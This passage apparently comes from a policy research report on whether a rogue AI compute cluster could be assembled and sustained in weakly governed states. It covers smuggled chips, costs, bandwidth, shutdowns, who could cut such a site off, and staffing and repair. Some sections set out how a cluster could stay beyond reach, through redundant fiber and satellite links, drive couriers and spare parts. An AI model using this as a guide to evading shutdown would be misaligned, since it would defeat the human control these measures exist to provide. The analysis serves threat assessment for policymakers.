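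Several smaller cases followed similar routes. In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people and said the group had already sent about 400 A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand (U.S. Department of Justice, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Three other people allegedly tried to buy chips worth millions of dollars from a California company and ship them through Thailand. In December 2025, prosecutors in Houston announced a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, in which a Texas company and its owner had already pleaded guilty.

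Asian governments have brought cases too. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth about $390 million, which went to Malaysia and possibly beyond. An anonymous tip prompted the investigation. Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's much newer B300 chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

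We can use the prices in Lui's order to convert these sums into computing power. The order works out to about $281,000 per eight-chip server, or $35,000 per chip.

| Case | Alleged amount | Rough equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | 400 A100s | 125 |
| Houston | $160 million | 4,500 |
| Lui | $300 million | 8,500 |
| Singapore | $390 million | 11,000 |
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion | 71,000 |

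The dollar conversions are crude because some of Lui's servers contained older A100s and some other cases probably involved newer chips that give more computing power per dollar. But they show that a single small company could allegedly obtain most of a mid-size cluster, and that the largest case could have supplied most of a large one.

The arrests also came late. Lui's servers allegedly left in 2023 and 2024, at least two years before his arrest, so a cluster built from them could have finished several training runs by then. Prosecutions may deter other smugglers, but authorities rarely recover the chips.

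Chip sales to a company may continue even when officials strongly suspect it of smuggling. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that several agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, on a list of suspected smugglers. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* reports that a senator then asked why the Commerce Department had not acted on a classified warning about the company in May.

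### How many chips are missing

Court cases include only the smugglers who got caught. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Center for a New American Security, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the researchers had to rely on news reports, sellers' advertisements and other indirect evidence. Even the lowest estimate would fill a mid-size cluster. No comparable public estimate seems to exist for other destinations.

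Another approach is to start with all the chips manufacturers have sold and count how many have a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unidentified owners.

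Those 3.36 million would fill 336 mid-size clusters, but most of them are probably in ordinary places such as universities, banks, hospitals and small cloud companies, whose individual purchases outside researchers can't easily trace. "Untraced" means only that Epoch AI could not assign the chips to a large owner from public information.

Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only about 15% of the world's AI chips, so for most chips it knows the owner but not the location. It also knows little about who rents them. An estimate based on sales could credit chips to the wrong company if false paperwork names a buyer in Malaysia.

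A mid-size cluster is 0.05% of 20.2 million, far less than the likely error in any of these figures, so the count can't be used to determine whether a weakly governed state already has one. The count is more useful for very large clusters. A secret frontier cluster would need nearly a third of the chips in the "other" group, and that many probably couldn't disappear without leaving a gap in somebody's accounts.

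Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could still control newly made chips by tracking each one from the factory to a monitored building. Their argument doesn't depend on the size of the cluster, although they accept that stealing chips in transit becomes more useful as the number needed falls. Barnett also finds new chips easier to track than those already sold. Chips already sold are even harder to find once somebody has installed them.

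### Transit points and final hosts

In the public cases, the chips went through Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and similar places, and the destination, where known, was China. Weakly governed states do not appear in these cases as transit points or final hosts. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports Southeast Asian transit points and seemingly legitimate companies across five American prosecutions.

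Good transit countries for smuggled chips have busy ports, banks and a real data center industry. An order for a thousand servers from Kuala Lumpur looked normal and, until November 2026, needed no license. The same order from Mogadishu would need a license that the US government would almost certainly deny, and it would seem odd to any salesperson who knew how little electricity the city has. This supports the view that functioning but lax states are more useful to smugglers than collapsed ones, at least for buying chips.

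The chips end up in China because Chinese companies want them badly and can pay a premium. Anyone in Libya who got hold of a thousand servers could probably make more by reselling them to China than by running them. A rogue cluster would stay in Libya only if its operator had a reason other than money to keep it there.

But the cases are also strongly biased, because American investigators are looking for shipments to China, and a shipment of a few dozen servers to Libya might never be prosecuted. The absence of past cases also does not show that the route is physically difficult. Anyone who can get a container of servers to Malaysia under false papers has already done the hard part, and customs checks at a militia-controlled port are unlikely to be stricter than China's. If the militia was part of the deal, getting the servers through the port would be easier than the earlier stages.

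The November rule will probably shift smuggling routes. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centers there will have to disclose chip imports and power use. Smugglers who find Malaysia too risky could try other countries that need no license and have decent ports, which might include Kenya. Washington can make two threats that work on governments that control their ports. The rule lets it add more countries to its list, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), and the Commerce Department says it could also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

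### The price of a cluster

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has 199,000 H100-equivalents and cost $9 billion. That is about $45,000 per H100-equivalent for a complete data center, or $450 million for a mid-size cluster of 10,000.

The average does not show the large fall in the price of compute. Epoch AI puts the cost of each of the three buildings at about $3 billion, and they use similar amounts of power but contain different generations of chips.

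| Building | Start of operation | H100-equivalents | Cost of each | Cost of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | April 2024 | 40,000 | $75,000 | $750 million |
| Second | November 2024 | 48,000 | $63,000 | $630 million |
| Third | June 2026 | 111,000 | $27,000 | $270 million |

These figures are estimates, and the buildings' equal costs suggest that Epoch AI calculated them mainly from the buildings' power. Google also designs its own chips, so it avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin. A buyer who needs a smuggler would pay more for the chips and would also have to pay people to ignore the smuggling.

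At the price in Lui's order, $281,000 per server, the 1,250 servers in a cluster of 10,000 H100s would cost about $350 million. Adding a network, cooling, generators and a building could easily bring the total to $450 million. If smugglers charged 50% extra for the servers, the total would exceed $600 million. By comparison, a year's diesel for a 20 MW site would cost about $46 million at a dollar a liter.

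The table uses the Omaha average for all four sizes.

| Size | Approximate cost | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Room-size | $4.5 million | A few percent of al-Shabaab's yearly income |
| Mid-size | $450 million | More than Somalia's federal government raised at home in 2024 |
| Large | $4.5 billion | About a quarter of Congo's yearly budget |
| Frontier | $45 billion | Roughly Libya's yearly economic output |

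The smallest site that can run a current open model is much cheaper than any of these. At Lui's price, the one H100 server needed for Kimi K2.6 costs about $281,000, and the four needed for Kimi K3 cost $1.1 million. Many businesses in Mogadishu could pay for a site of this size.

### Who could pay

Estimates of al-Shabaab's income usually start at around $100 million a year. At that level, a mid-size cluster would take more than four years of the group's entire income, and the group also has a war to pay for. In eastern Congo, United Nations experts estimated in 2024 that the M23 rebels earned about $800,000 a month from taxes on minerals around the town of Rubaya. A year of that money would buy two room-size clusters.

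Some criminals have far more. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, enough for three mid-size clusters. In October 2025, American prosecutors moved to seize about $15 billion in Bitcoin in a case against the chairman of Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate they accuse of running online scams from guarded compounds. That would pay for 33 mid-size clusters, or three large ones.

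North Korea and Cambodia are on the American embargo list, but their governments control their territory. So the richest groups that might want a cluster tend to have ties to permissive states, while armed groups in the weakest states can usually afford only a room-size one. Libya is a partial exception because its rival authorities have spent more than $20 billion in a year, mostly from oil. An official who controls a small part of that could buy a mid-size cluster without asking anyone else.

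Renting is cheaper than buying at first. At the $2 an hour per chip that Hyperstack charged, renting 10,000 H100s for a year would cost $175 million, including electricity and staff. An operator would need to use its own cluster for about two and a half years before buying became cheaper, and longer once power is included. Few people would build in Somalia to save money, so the reason for buying would have to be that nobody else could switch the chips off.

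### Old chips and replacements

Companies in the hubs will replace millions of H100s over the next few years, and many of the old ones will probably go to second-hand dealers. US controls still apply when someone resells a chip abroad, but dealers far outnumber chip makers and know less about export law. Used chips are therefore likely to become the easiest kind for a weakly governed state to obtain.

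Buying A100s, which are a generation older than H100s, saves less than it seems. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so a mid-size cluster needs 32,000 of them. At Lui's price for H100s, an A100 is the better buy only if it costs less than $11,000, including its share of the server. The cluster would also need about 26 MW of IT power at the servers' maximum rating, twice as much as with H100s, plus more cooling and 4,000 servers instead of 1,250. This hardly matters for a few servers in a back room, but a mid-size site running on diesel would need twice as many fuel convoys.

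Chips also wear out. Over 54 days of training Llama 3.1, Meta recorded 220 faults in its roughly 16,000 chips or their memory. If every fault had ruined a chip, the annual loss would be about 9%, but many faults need only a restart, so the actual loss is probably lower. A cluster that lost 5% of its chips a year and could not replace them would still have 81% after four years, or 69% if it lost 9% a year. A good stock of spare parts would slow the decline.

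NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* quotes Nvidia as saying that smuggling is a losing proposition "legally, economically and technically". The company has an interest in saying so, but buyers of smuggled chips do lose the warranty and support from Nvidia's engineers. This would hurt a large training run most. An inference site would lose capacity over several years rather than close.

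An operator who can wait gets more compute for the same money. Epoch AI projects that by late 2028 the Omaha site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents at a total cost of $15 billion, or less than $17,000 each. At that price, a mid-size cluster would cost $166 million.

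## Internet links: cables, satellites and shutdowns

A mid-size cluster that only runs models needs little bandwidth. A token is about four bytes of text, so 100,000 copies that each write 50 tokens a second need:

link = 100,000 copies × 50 tokens per second × 4 bytes × 8 bits ≈ 160 Mbit/s

A good household fiber connection can carry that traffic. A room-size cluster running a thousand copies would need 1.6 Mbit/s, which a mobile phone can provide. A connection is therefore much easier to find than 20 MW of power. The greater risk is that somebody cuts the connection.

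### What agents send and receive

If agents also read 25 tokens for each one they write, and 95% of the tokens they read come from the cache, they take in about 1.25 new tokens per token written. This adds at most 200 Mbit/s of traffic, and less if programs running at the site produce much of the new text.

Browsing uses far more data. The table assumes 100 kilobytes for the text of a web page, 2.5 megabytes for a page with its images and scripts, and 2 Mbit/s for a video call.

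| Activity of 100,000 copies | Link needed |
|---|---|
| Writing text | 160 Mbit/s |
| Reading new text | up to 200 Mbit/s |
| Opening one page a minute, text only | 1.3 Gbit/s |
| One copy in a hundred on a video call | 2 Gbit/s |
| Opening one complete page a minute | 33 Gbit/s |

Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026) puts normal traffic at Uganda's main internet exchange at about 72 Gbit/s. Agents that loaded full web pages all day would use nearly half that much, while agents that mostly wrote code would use less than 1% of it. An operator in a poor country would therefore have good reason to stop agents from loading images.

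The model is a large file, but the operator has to download it only once. At 100 Mbit/s, a terabyte of weights takes 22 hours, and Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes take about 35 hours. A traveler could also bring the weights on a drive.

### From the sea to the site

Submarine cables carry nearly all data between continents. A cable comes ashore at a landing station, and fiber along roads, railways or power lines carries the traffic inland. To reach the rest of the world, the site's internet provider pays a transit provider, a larger network that carries other companies' traffic. At an exchange point, local networks pass traffic directly to each other, so a message between two people in Accra does not have to go through London.

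| Country | Submarine cables | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia | At least three | Fiber to neighbors, satellite |
| Libya | At least three | Fiber to neighbors, satellite |
| Congo | One for about a decade, with a second arriving recently | Fiber to neighbors, satellite |
| Niger | None | Fiber through Burkina Faso to Benin, satellite |
| Afghanistan | None | Fiber to Pakistan, Iran and Central Asia, satellite |

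The counts for the three coastal countries are approximate. Somalia's cables land in Mogadishu, Bosaso and Berbera, which are under three separate authorities, so no single authority can disconnect the whole country at the landing points. Congo has only about 40 km of coast, more than 1,500 km from the fighting in the east, so a site in the east would more likely connect through Uganda or Rwanda.

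Landlocked countries depend on their neighbors' cables and on their neighbors' willingness to keep them running. TeleGeography (2024) lists Botswana, Burkina Faso, Zambia and Zimbabwe among those that rely on the cables along Africa's west coast. When Cameroon shut down its internet in 2025, the neighboring Central African Republic also lost service.

### When cables break

On March 14, 2024, the WACS, MainOne, ACE and SAT-3 cables failed off Côte d'Ivoire. The Internet Society's *2024 West Africa Submarine Cable Outage Report* (2024) describes a near-total outage in the country, although one other cable there still worked. SAT-3 was back in service within about three weeks. The operators expected the last repair, on MainOne, to take up to nine weeks.

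Ghana had five cables, but the four that failed had supplied 98% of its international bandwidth in 2022, according to Africa Bandwidth Maps (2024). The regulator put the loss at nearly 1,600 Gbit/s, and capacity was still below normal two weeks later. The number of cables therefore overstates a country's protection when several cables run through the same stretch of sea.

Yet the surviving cable had carried 30 Gbit/s in 2022, almost 200 times what a mid-size cluster needs for its text traffic. After a break like this, the operator has to compete for the remaining capacity, but one who can pay for 10,000 chips can outbid most other customers. Niger also stayed online, using satellites and its overland route to Benin (Internet Society, 2024). Exchange points in the affected countries kept working, so a cluster could still have reached local users.

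The Red Sea breaks of September 2025 affected more people but did less damage to each country's service. The monitoring group NetBlocks attributed poor connections in India, Pakistan and elsewhere to failures in two cables near Jeddah, SMW4 and IMEWE (Fortune, 2025). Kentik (2025), a company that analyzes internet traffic, also had private reports of breaks in two more cables and considered a ship's anchor the most likely cause. Microsoft warned its cloud customers of delays, but carriers rerouted the traffic. Gulf News (2025) reported that repairs were expected to take two to six weeks.

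Cable repairs can take anywhere from about a day to months. Tanner, in *Pakistan’s internet back to normal after yet another fault on SEA-ME-WE 5*, describes a fault that engineers fixed within about a day. Gulf News reports that another Red Sea cable, PEACE, took three weeks to repair in March 2025, while AAE-1 broke in December 2024 and was out until April. Repair ships need good weather and permits, and the permits could take a long time where two governments claim the same waters.

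Cloudflare's reviews of the first half of 2026, which are not exhaustive, describe no cable failure as large as these two. *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026) reports one of the worse ones, a fiber cut in Saint Lucia that removed about 60% of the island's traffic for most of a day. One damaged cable can also affect a much larger country. Telecompaper's *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption* reports that damage to a cable between Tartous and Alexandria severely disrupted service across Syria.

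### Shutdowns by governments

Governments cut connections far more thoroughly than ships' anchors do. The digital rights group Access Now counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026, *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*). Conflict was the main trigger, accounting for 125 of them. The total includes blocks on single services such as WhatsApp, so most countries on the list did not lose all internet access.

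Myanmar had 95 shutdowns, Afghanistan four, Kenya three, Congo two and Libya one. Somalia is not listed. Its telecom companies are private, and its government would have trouble making them all obey a shutdown order. An armed group may be more able to force compliance. In 2014 al-Shabaab banned mobile internet, and Somalia's largest operator complied.

Nationwide shutdowns are usually short. The Taliban disconnected almost all of Afghanistan for about two days in autumn 2025. Cloudflare's traffic data show how long several others lasted.

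| Country | Start | Duration | Traffic lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanzania | October 2025 | at least 26 hours | over 90% |
| Uganda | January 2026 | just over 4 days, then partial service | nearly all |
| Republic of Congo | March 2026 | about 60 hours | nearly all |
| Iran | February 2026 | 88 days | over 99% |

Sudan also cut its internet ten times in April 2026, for about three and a half hours each time, to prevent exam cheating. The operators of an inference cluster could easily work around a schedule like that.

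### Iran in 2026 and who stayed online

Iran's government first cut internet access on January 8, 2026, during mass protests, and began to ease the restrictions later that month. It cut access again on February 28, within hours of the first American and Israeli airstrikes, and traffic fell to well under 1% of its previous level. Access began to return on May 26. Ohlsen reports that traffic was at 40% of its earlier level the next day and later settled near 59%.

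By April 5, Iran's internet shutdown was already the longest national shutdown on record, according to a NetBlocks estimate cited in Gulf News' *After months of blackout, Iran gives internet to select few*. But Madory (2026), in *Iran's Internet Blackout*, points to a longer one in Libya, which lasted nearly six months in 2011, when Libya had a fifteenth of Iran's population.

The Iranian state could cut the country off from the global internet because international traffic passes through very few gateways, chiefly those of the state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) measured the shutdown from outside the country. The company left most of Iran's addresses listed in the global routing system but discarded the data sent to them. Networks with different owners lost their connections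 at almost the same time, so the company probably made the cut at its own gateway. In April, 97% of Iranian address blocks did not answer the researchers' test messages, though ordinary firewalls could account for some of these failures.

Filterwatch (2026), which monitors Iranian censorship, found that in the first phase of the January shutdown the state cut even the domestic network, landlines and privileged users' SIM cards. Banks, government sites and approved news outlets came back first. By the second shutdown, the state had a working system of exemptions. Officials, state media and government allies had "white SIM cards" with unfiltered access, and a government spokesperson said access was going to people who could "carry the voice of the government further".

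Others could pay to get back online. Lister and Karimi (2026), in *Iran’s two-tier internet access fuels anger and exposes cracks in the regime*, describe "Internet Pro", a service for people with a business, academic or scientific role. The first operator to sell it belongs to a consortium close to the Revolutionary Guards. Extra data cost about 40,000 toman per gigabyte, five times the ordinary price.

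Even that price would be a minor expense for an AI operator. At 160 Mbit/s, a mid-size cluster sends about 1.7 terabytes a day, which would cost 69 million toman, or around $830. Fuel to run the same cluster on diesel would cost over $100,000 a day.

Some computers in data centers also stayed reachable. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka looked for machines visible on at least 12 of 14 days in the deepest part of the shutdown. The largest group, about 2,500, belonged to a mobile operator's core network, and 1,228 belonged to a hosting company, HostIran, whose traffic does pass through the state gateway. But several of the apparent exceptions were not real ones. The cloud company ArvanCloud, for instance, was reachable almost entirely through equipment abroad, which the gateway could not affect.

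A cluster whose operators had allies in the government could probably get an exemption. The operators would have to keep those allies, because a cluster sending terabytes a day might attract attention. Madory's *Internet and Airstrikes* describes a crackdown on Iranians who shared their exempt connections with others. The January shutdown also showed that a frightened government may cut off its own allies for a while. A rogue cluster in Iran would in effect have to be a client of the state, which fits a permissive state much better than a weakly governed one.

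### Satellites and the scam compounds in Myanmar

Satellite internet bypasses both undersea cables and the national gateway. A standard terminal for SpaceX's Starlink service typically downloads at about 50–250 Mbit/s and uploads at 10–30 Mbit/s. A room-size cluster could therefore send all its text through one terminal, while a mid-size cluster would need 6 to 16. Terminals close together share a satellite's capacity, so adding more would eventually stop helping. A site that needed tens of gigabits a second would still need fiber.

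The criminal compounds along Myanmar's border with Thailand have tested how dependable such a link is. They hold thousands of people who run romance and investment scams, in militia-controlled areas where Myanmar's police have little power. In February 2025, Thailand cut the cross-border internet connections. The compounds then installed many Starlink receivers, according to eNCA's *SpaceX says 'disabled' 2,500 Starlink devices at Myanmar scam centres*, which carries an investigation by the news agency AFP.

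The response came eight months later. In October, Myanmar's army raided one compound, KK Park, and found 30 sets of equipment from Starlink, which had no license to operate in the country. SpaceX then announced that it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals "in the vicinity of suspected 'scam centers'", according to The Record's *SpaceX disables more than 2,000 Starlink devices used in Myanmar scam compounds*. SpaceX did not say when it had disabled them. Slashdot's *SpaceX Disables 2,500 Starlink Terminals Allegedly Used By Asian Scam Centers* quotes Ars Technica as explaining that the company can switch off individual terminals by their identification numbers.

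By then a US Senate committee had begun to investigate, and in November the Justice Department obtained warrants to seize terminals at several compounds. Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* describes Starlink's response to the pressure as minimal. PBS found that the fraud continued after the raids and disconnections.

An American company thus remotely cut off some 80 times as many terminals as the army had found in its raid. Sastry and colleagues describe chips as excludable, and the satellite link is excludable too, even when a militia holds the hardware. A rogue AI cluster would probably be cut off faster than the fraudsters were, if anyone knew which terminals it used, but the eight-month delay shows how slow the response can be when nobody treats it as urgent.

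Governments and armed forces, like SpaceX, can interfere with satellite internet, and they do so by jamming signals and seizing equipment. Rosson and Anthonio count 14 shutdowns of low-orbit satellite internet in seven countries in 2025, compared with four in 2024. In Iran, owning a terminal can lead to arrest. A software fault also took Starlink down worldwide in July 2025, according to TechRadar. Older satellites in high orbits have other owners, but they add about half a second of delay to each exchange and usually cost more for the same capacity.

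### Who could cut a cluster off

| Who | How | What else goes dark |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever holds the surrounding land | Cutting the fiber | A few neighbors |
| The local internet provider | Closing the account | Nothing |
| The national government | Orders to gateways and phone companies | Often the whole country, apart from exempt users |
| A neighboring country | Cutting cross-border fiber | A border region, or most of a landlocked country |
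| A foreign transit provider | Discarding traffic from certain addresses | Nothing, or one local network |
| A satellite operator | Disabling terminals | Nothing, or other users nearby |

The precise methods require knowing where the cluster is or which addresses it uses. The local provider is most likely to know, but in a militia's territory it may be afraid to act or may belong to the militia. A foreign transit provider is safer from retaliation and can act on a court order. But several networks may carry the cluster's traffic, and all of them would have to cooperate.

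Shutting down a whole country's internet requires no such knowledge but is very expensive. Lister and Karimi cite an estimate that Iran's blackout cost Iranians about $1.8 billion in two months, or $30 million a day. At that rate, 15 days without internet cost as much as a mid-size cluster. A poorer country would lose less, but if its government had soldiers who could reach the site, sending them would still be better.

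An operator with fiber in two directions and some satellite terminals could lose any one link and keep running. Several companies or governments would have to act at about the same time to cut the cluster off completely. That is feasible for the United States, which has influence over SpaceX and many transit providers, but much harder for Somalia or Libya.

### What an isolated cluster could still do

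The chips keep working without a connection, and most tasks that suit unreliable power also suit an isolated site. Agents could still search for flaws in software if they had a copy of it, or work on designing a pathogen. The operator could also train a model on data already at the site. If the domestic network survived, the cluster could serve users inside the country.

A population of AI agents cut off from the internet could not break into computers abroad, negotiate ransoms, run scams or earn money from foreign customers. It would also lose contact with copies of the model elsewhere. One that lived on its own income would soon have trouble paying for fuel and guards, while one with a rich patron could wait for months.

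Messengers carrying drives could replace part of the link. One terabyte drive a day moves as much data as a steady 93 Mbit/s connection, and two would hold everything 100,000 copies wrote in a day. The delay would rule out a live computer break-in but would matter little for finished malware or a pathogen design, either of which would fit on a memory card.

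## Who would build, guard and repair the site

A mid-size cluster needs roughly 40 skilled people to run and perhaps a few hundred to build. Most of the trades exist even in Somalia, where private companies run diesel power plants and phone networks. The scarcest workers are engineers who can keep thousands of chips training together, but a site that only runs finished models has little need for them. Guards are easier to hire than engineers, but they or their commander could take the equipment.

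### The crew

JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia*, a study by the research staff of Virginia's legislature, says a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers. Half are direct employees, such as facility managers, engineers and technicians, and the rest are contractors, including electricians, pipefitters and guards. A smaller site can't reduce its staff in proportion to its size, because keeping one post filled day and night takes four or five people.

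The table gives rough estimates based on JLARC's figure, round-the-clock shifts and the failure rates below. It assumes that the site generates its own power and that guards fill at least ten posts.

| Trade | Mid-size | Large | Where an operator could find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians and generator mechanics | 10–15 | 40–60 | Locally, with a few specialists from abroad |
| Cooling technicians | 5 | 15–20 | Locally for air conditioning, abroad for liquid cooling |
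| Hardware technicians | 5–10 | 15–30 | Locally, after training |
| Network and software engineers | 5–10 | 20–30 | Mostly abroad, working remotely |
| Managers and storekeepers | 5 | 10–20 | Some of each |
| Guards | 50–100 | 200 or more | Locally |

Generators need the most routine work. A diesel engine typically needs fresh oil and filters every 250 to 500 hours, so a site with ten engines running constantly would have to service one every day or two. Somali power companies already employ people who do this, and Libya's oil industry employs mechanics who know gas engines.

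Wages would be a minor expense. JLARC puts average pay at Virginia's data centers at about $100,000 a year. If 20 foreign specialists each cost three times that and 100 guards each earned $1,000 a month, the total would be $7.2 million a year, compared with about $46 million for diesel.

Finding the specialists is harder than paying them. In the *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), 53% of operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates, up from 46% a year earlier. Electrical work was one of the two most common skills gaps. The operators surveyed are mostly legal employers in safe places. A rogue operator would have to recruit for a war zone, though it would need only a few dozen people. It would also have to keep them, because anyone who quit could reveal the site.

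### Building with containers

According to JLARC, a data center building usually takes 12 to 18 months to construct, with about 1,500 people working on it at the peak. Workers clear the land, put up steel and concrete, and install the electrical and cooling systems. Teague and colleagues estimate that tens of thousands of firms worldwide can do this kind of work on land. Foreign contractors have built mines in Congo and oil terminals in Libya, so a large site could be built where somebody can protect the builders for a year or more.

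Prefabricated containers reduce on-site work, because a factory installs the racks, pipes and wiring before delivery. The American company Subsea Cloud advertises a 20-foot container that holds about 800 ordinary servers and draws roughly 1 MW. The company designed it for the seabed, and Teague and colleagues found no independent evidence that one is operating. But the Bitcoin miners at Virunga have shown that simpler containers work on land in eastern Congo.

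Ten to fifteen 1 MW containers could house a mid-size cluster. A local crew of a few dozen could probably pour the concrete pads and connect the power, cooling and fiber in a few months. The containers would not reduce the daily repair work, and technicians would have less room to do it. They would also make theft easier, because a thief could drive away with all the GPUs from a container on one truck. One container could hold 800 to 1,000 H100s, worth about $28–35 million at the price in Lui's order.

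### Why one fault stops a training run

Because the chips in an ordinary training run exchange results at every step, one failed server stops them all. The communication software usually needs a complete list of participants when it starts, so the operator has to replace the failed server, reconnect all the chips and reload the last saved state.

Meta's Llama 3 run is still the usual reference for how often failures interrupt large training runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes about 78% of the run's unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower failure rate for a newer Meta run. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers a much smaller cluster of 63 servers, used to train a Korean model. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an older Meta figure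 for jobs on 1,024 chips.

| Cluster or job | Reported rate | Same rate on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 16,384 chips | 419 interruptions in 54 days | 4.7 a day |
| Newer Meta run, about 32,000 chips | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | 2.9 a day |
| Lablup, 504 chips | 17 failures in 55 days | 6.1 a day |
| Older Meta jobs, 1,024 chips | One failure every 7.9 hours | 30 a day |

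The last figure is far above the others and may be too high because it was scaled up from a small job. Three to six interruptions a day is a reasonable range for a mid-size cluster with a competent crew. The first months would probably be worse. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a Spanish-led family of models, notes that a new cluster is more likely to contain faulty chips.

The effect of these interruptions depends on how quickly the crew can restart the run. With five interruptions a day and ten minutes to recover from each, the cluster would be training 97% of the time. When Lablup's cluster was restarted by hand, the median downtime was 3.3 hours. With that much downtime per interruption, a mid-size cluster with three to six interruptions a day would be training only 55–71% of the time.

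Frequent failures are a more serious problem for large clusters. Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 chips. The failure rate per chip was nearly three times that of their 32,000-chip run. Restarting all the chips takes up to ten minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training. Meta raised this to 80% by dividing the chips into groups, so that the rest could keep training while one group recovered. An operator would need very good engineers or a copy of Meta's software to do the same.

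Some faults slow a server without stopping it, and the whole run then slows to that server's pace. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 chips in which 59% of large jobs had this problem and took 35% longer on average. A faulty chip can also produce wrong numbers without reporting an error. Meta traced 37 such interruptions to seven servers, and some investigations took several days. A local technician can replace a faulty server once someone has identified it, but few people have the experience to do that.

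Server failures disrupt inference much less than training. In the earlier example of 625 pairs of servers, a dead server would stop one pair and remove 0.16% of the site's capacity. If a server in another pair failed, a technician could combine the two surviving servers into a new pair.

### Local hands and remote experts

Remote engineers or software can handle many faults. Ten of Lablup's 17 failures were of types for which the recommended response is a reset, a reboot or a restart of the program. Meta's tool for finding the server holding up a run identified the right one in 97.8% of about 1,500 failures that engineers caused deliberately. Often the remaining task is to swap that machine for another.

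A novice could replace a drive, a power supply or a whole server with instructions from an engineer abroad or an AI system watching through a phone camera. Such guidance is not well suited to high-voltage work, where one mistake can kill the technician, or to repairing a coolant leak above running servers.

Professional operators are cautious about giving AI more control. Donnellan and colleagues found that 71% would trust a well-trained AI system to analyze sensor data or rank alarms, but only 16% would let it change the configuration of electrical and mechanical equipment. The survey measured trust, not how well AI systems perform these tasks, and a rogue operator might accept more risk. In the same survey, 89% of those who had suffered a significant outage said better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it. Much of the work is therefore careful routine, which an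 AI system could help an inexperienced crew follow.

Remote help is least dependable in an emergency. A cut cable disconnects the engineers abroad, and a power failure shuts down an AI adviser that runs on the cluster. The operator could keep the adviser running on one or two servers with batteries, but somebody on site would still have to know how to restart a generator.

### A cluster without spare parts

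Lablup's cluster had three spare servers for the 60 in use. A mid-size cluster with the same proportion would have about 60 spares, which would cost $17 million at Lui's price. How long the spares would last depends on how many failures are permanent, but published figures rarely separate permanent failures from faults that a reset can fix.

At the annual loss rates of 5–9% considered earlier, most of the chips would still work after four years. But many of the working chips would be useless unless technicians moved them between servers, because large models generally need all eight chips in a server. The table assumes that failures occur at random and that the site has no spares.

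| Chips lost per year | Complete servers after 1 year, no repairs | The same, with chips moved between servers | After 4 years, no repairs | The same, with chips moved between servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 95% | 19% | 81% |
| 9% | 47% | 91% | 5% | 69% |

A few skilled technicians could therefore keep most of the cluster running. The figures that assume no repairs are somewhat too pessimistic, because failures tend to recur in the same machines. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for over half the times operators excluded a server from a job, and the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) says that machines with earlier faults are more likely to fail again, even after repair. An operator would benefit from taking such servers apart early and using their working parts elsewhere.

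Other evidence points to faster decay. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures during inference, cites monthly hardware failure rates of 2–5% at IBM, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. If each failure disabled a whole server and nobody could repair it, 54–78% of the servers would still work after a year and only 9–38% after four years. The 60 spares would last 1 to 2.5 months. An operator cut off from the manufacturer would probably see results between IBM's figures and the better ones in the table.

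The sealed servers that Microsoft sank off Orkney failed far less often than similar servers on land, but they contained no AI chips. An operator could copy some of the sealed servers' conditions by keeping the hall clean and dry and letting few people in. Generators, pumps and fans would still wear out, though their parts are easier to buy than AI chips.

### Paying for protection

The French cement company Lafarge bought a plant at Jalabiya in northern Syria for $680 million in 2008. Production began in 2010, shortly before the civil war. Premium Times' *Lafarge, it's former executives convicted of financing terrorism* reports that the company evacuated its foreign staff in 2012 but left Syrian employees to run the plant.

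In April 2026 a Paris court convicted Lafarge and eight former executives of financing terrorism. The Brussels Times' *French cement manufacturer found guilty of financing jihadists in Syria* reports that Lafarge paid nearly €5.6 million to three groups, including Islamic State. According to Ta Nea's *«Βόμβα» στη Γαλλία* (2026), €800,000 of this was for safe passage and €1.6 million was for raw materials from quarries that Islamic State controlled. The payments ended in September 2014, when Islamic State seized Lafarge's plant.

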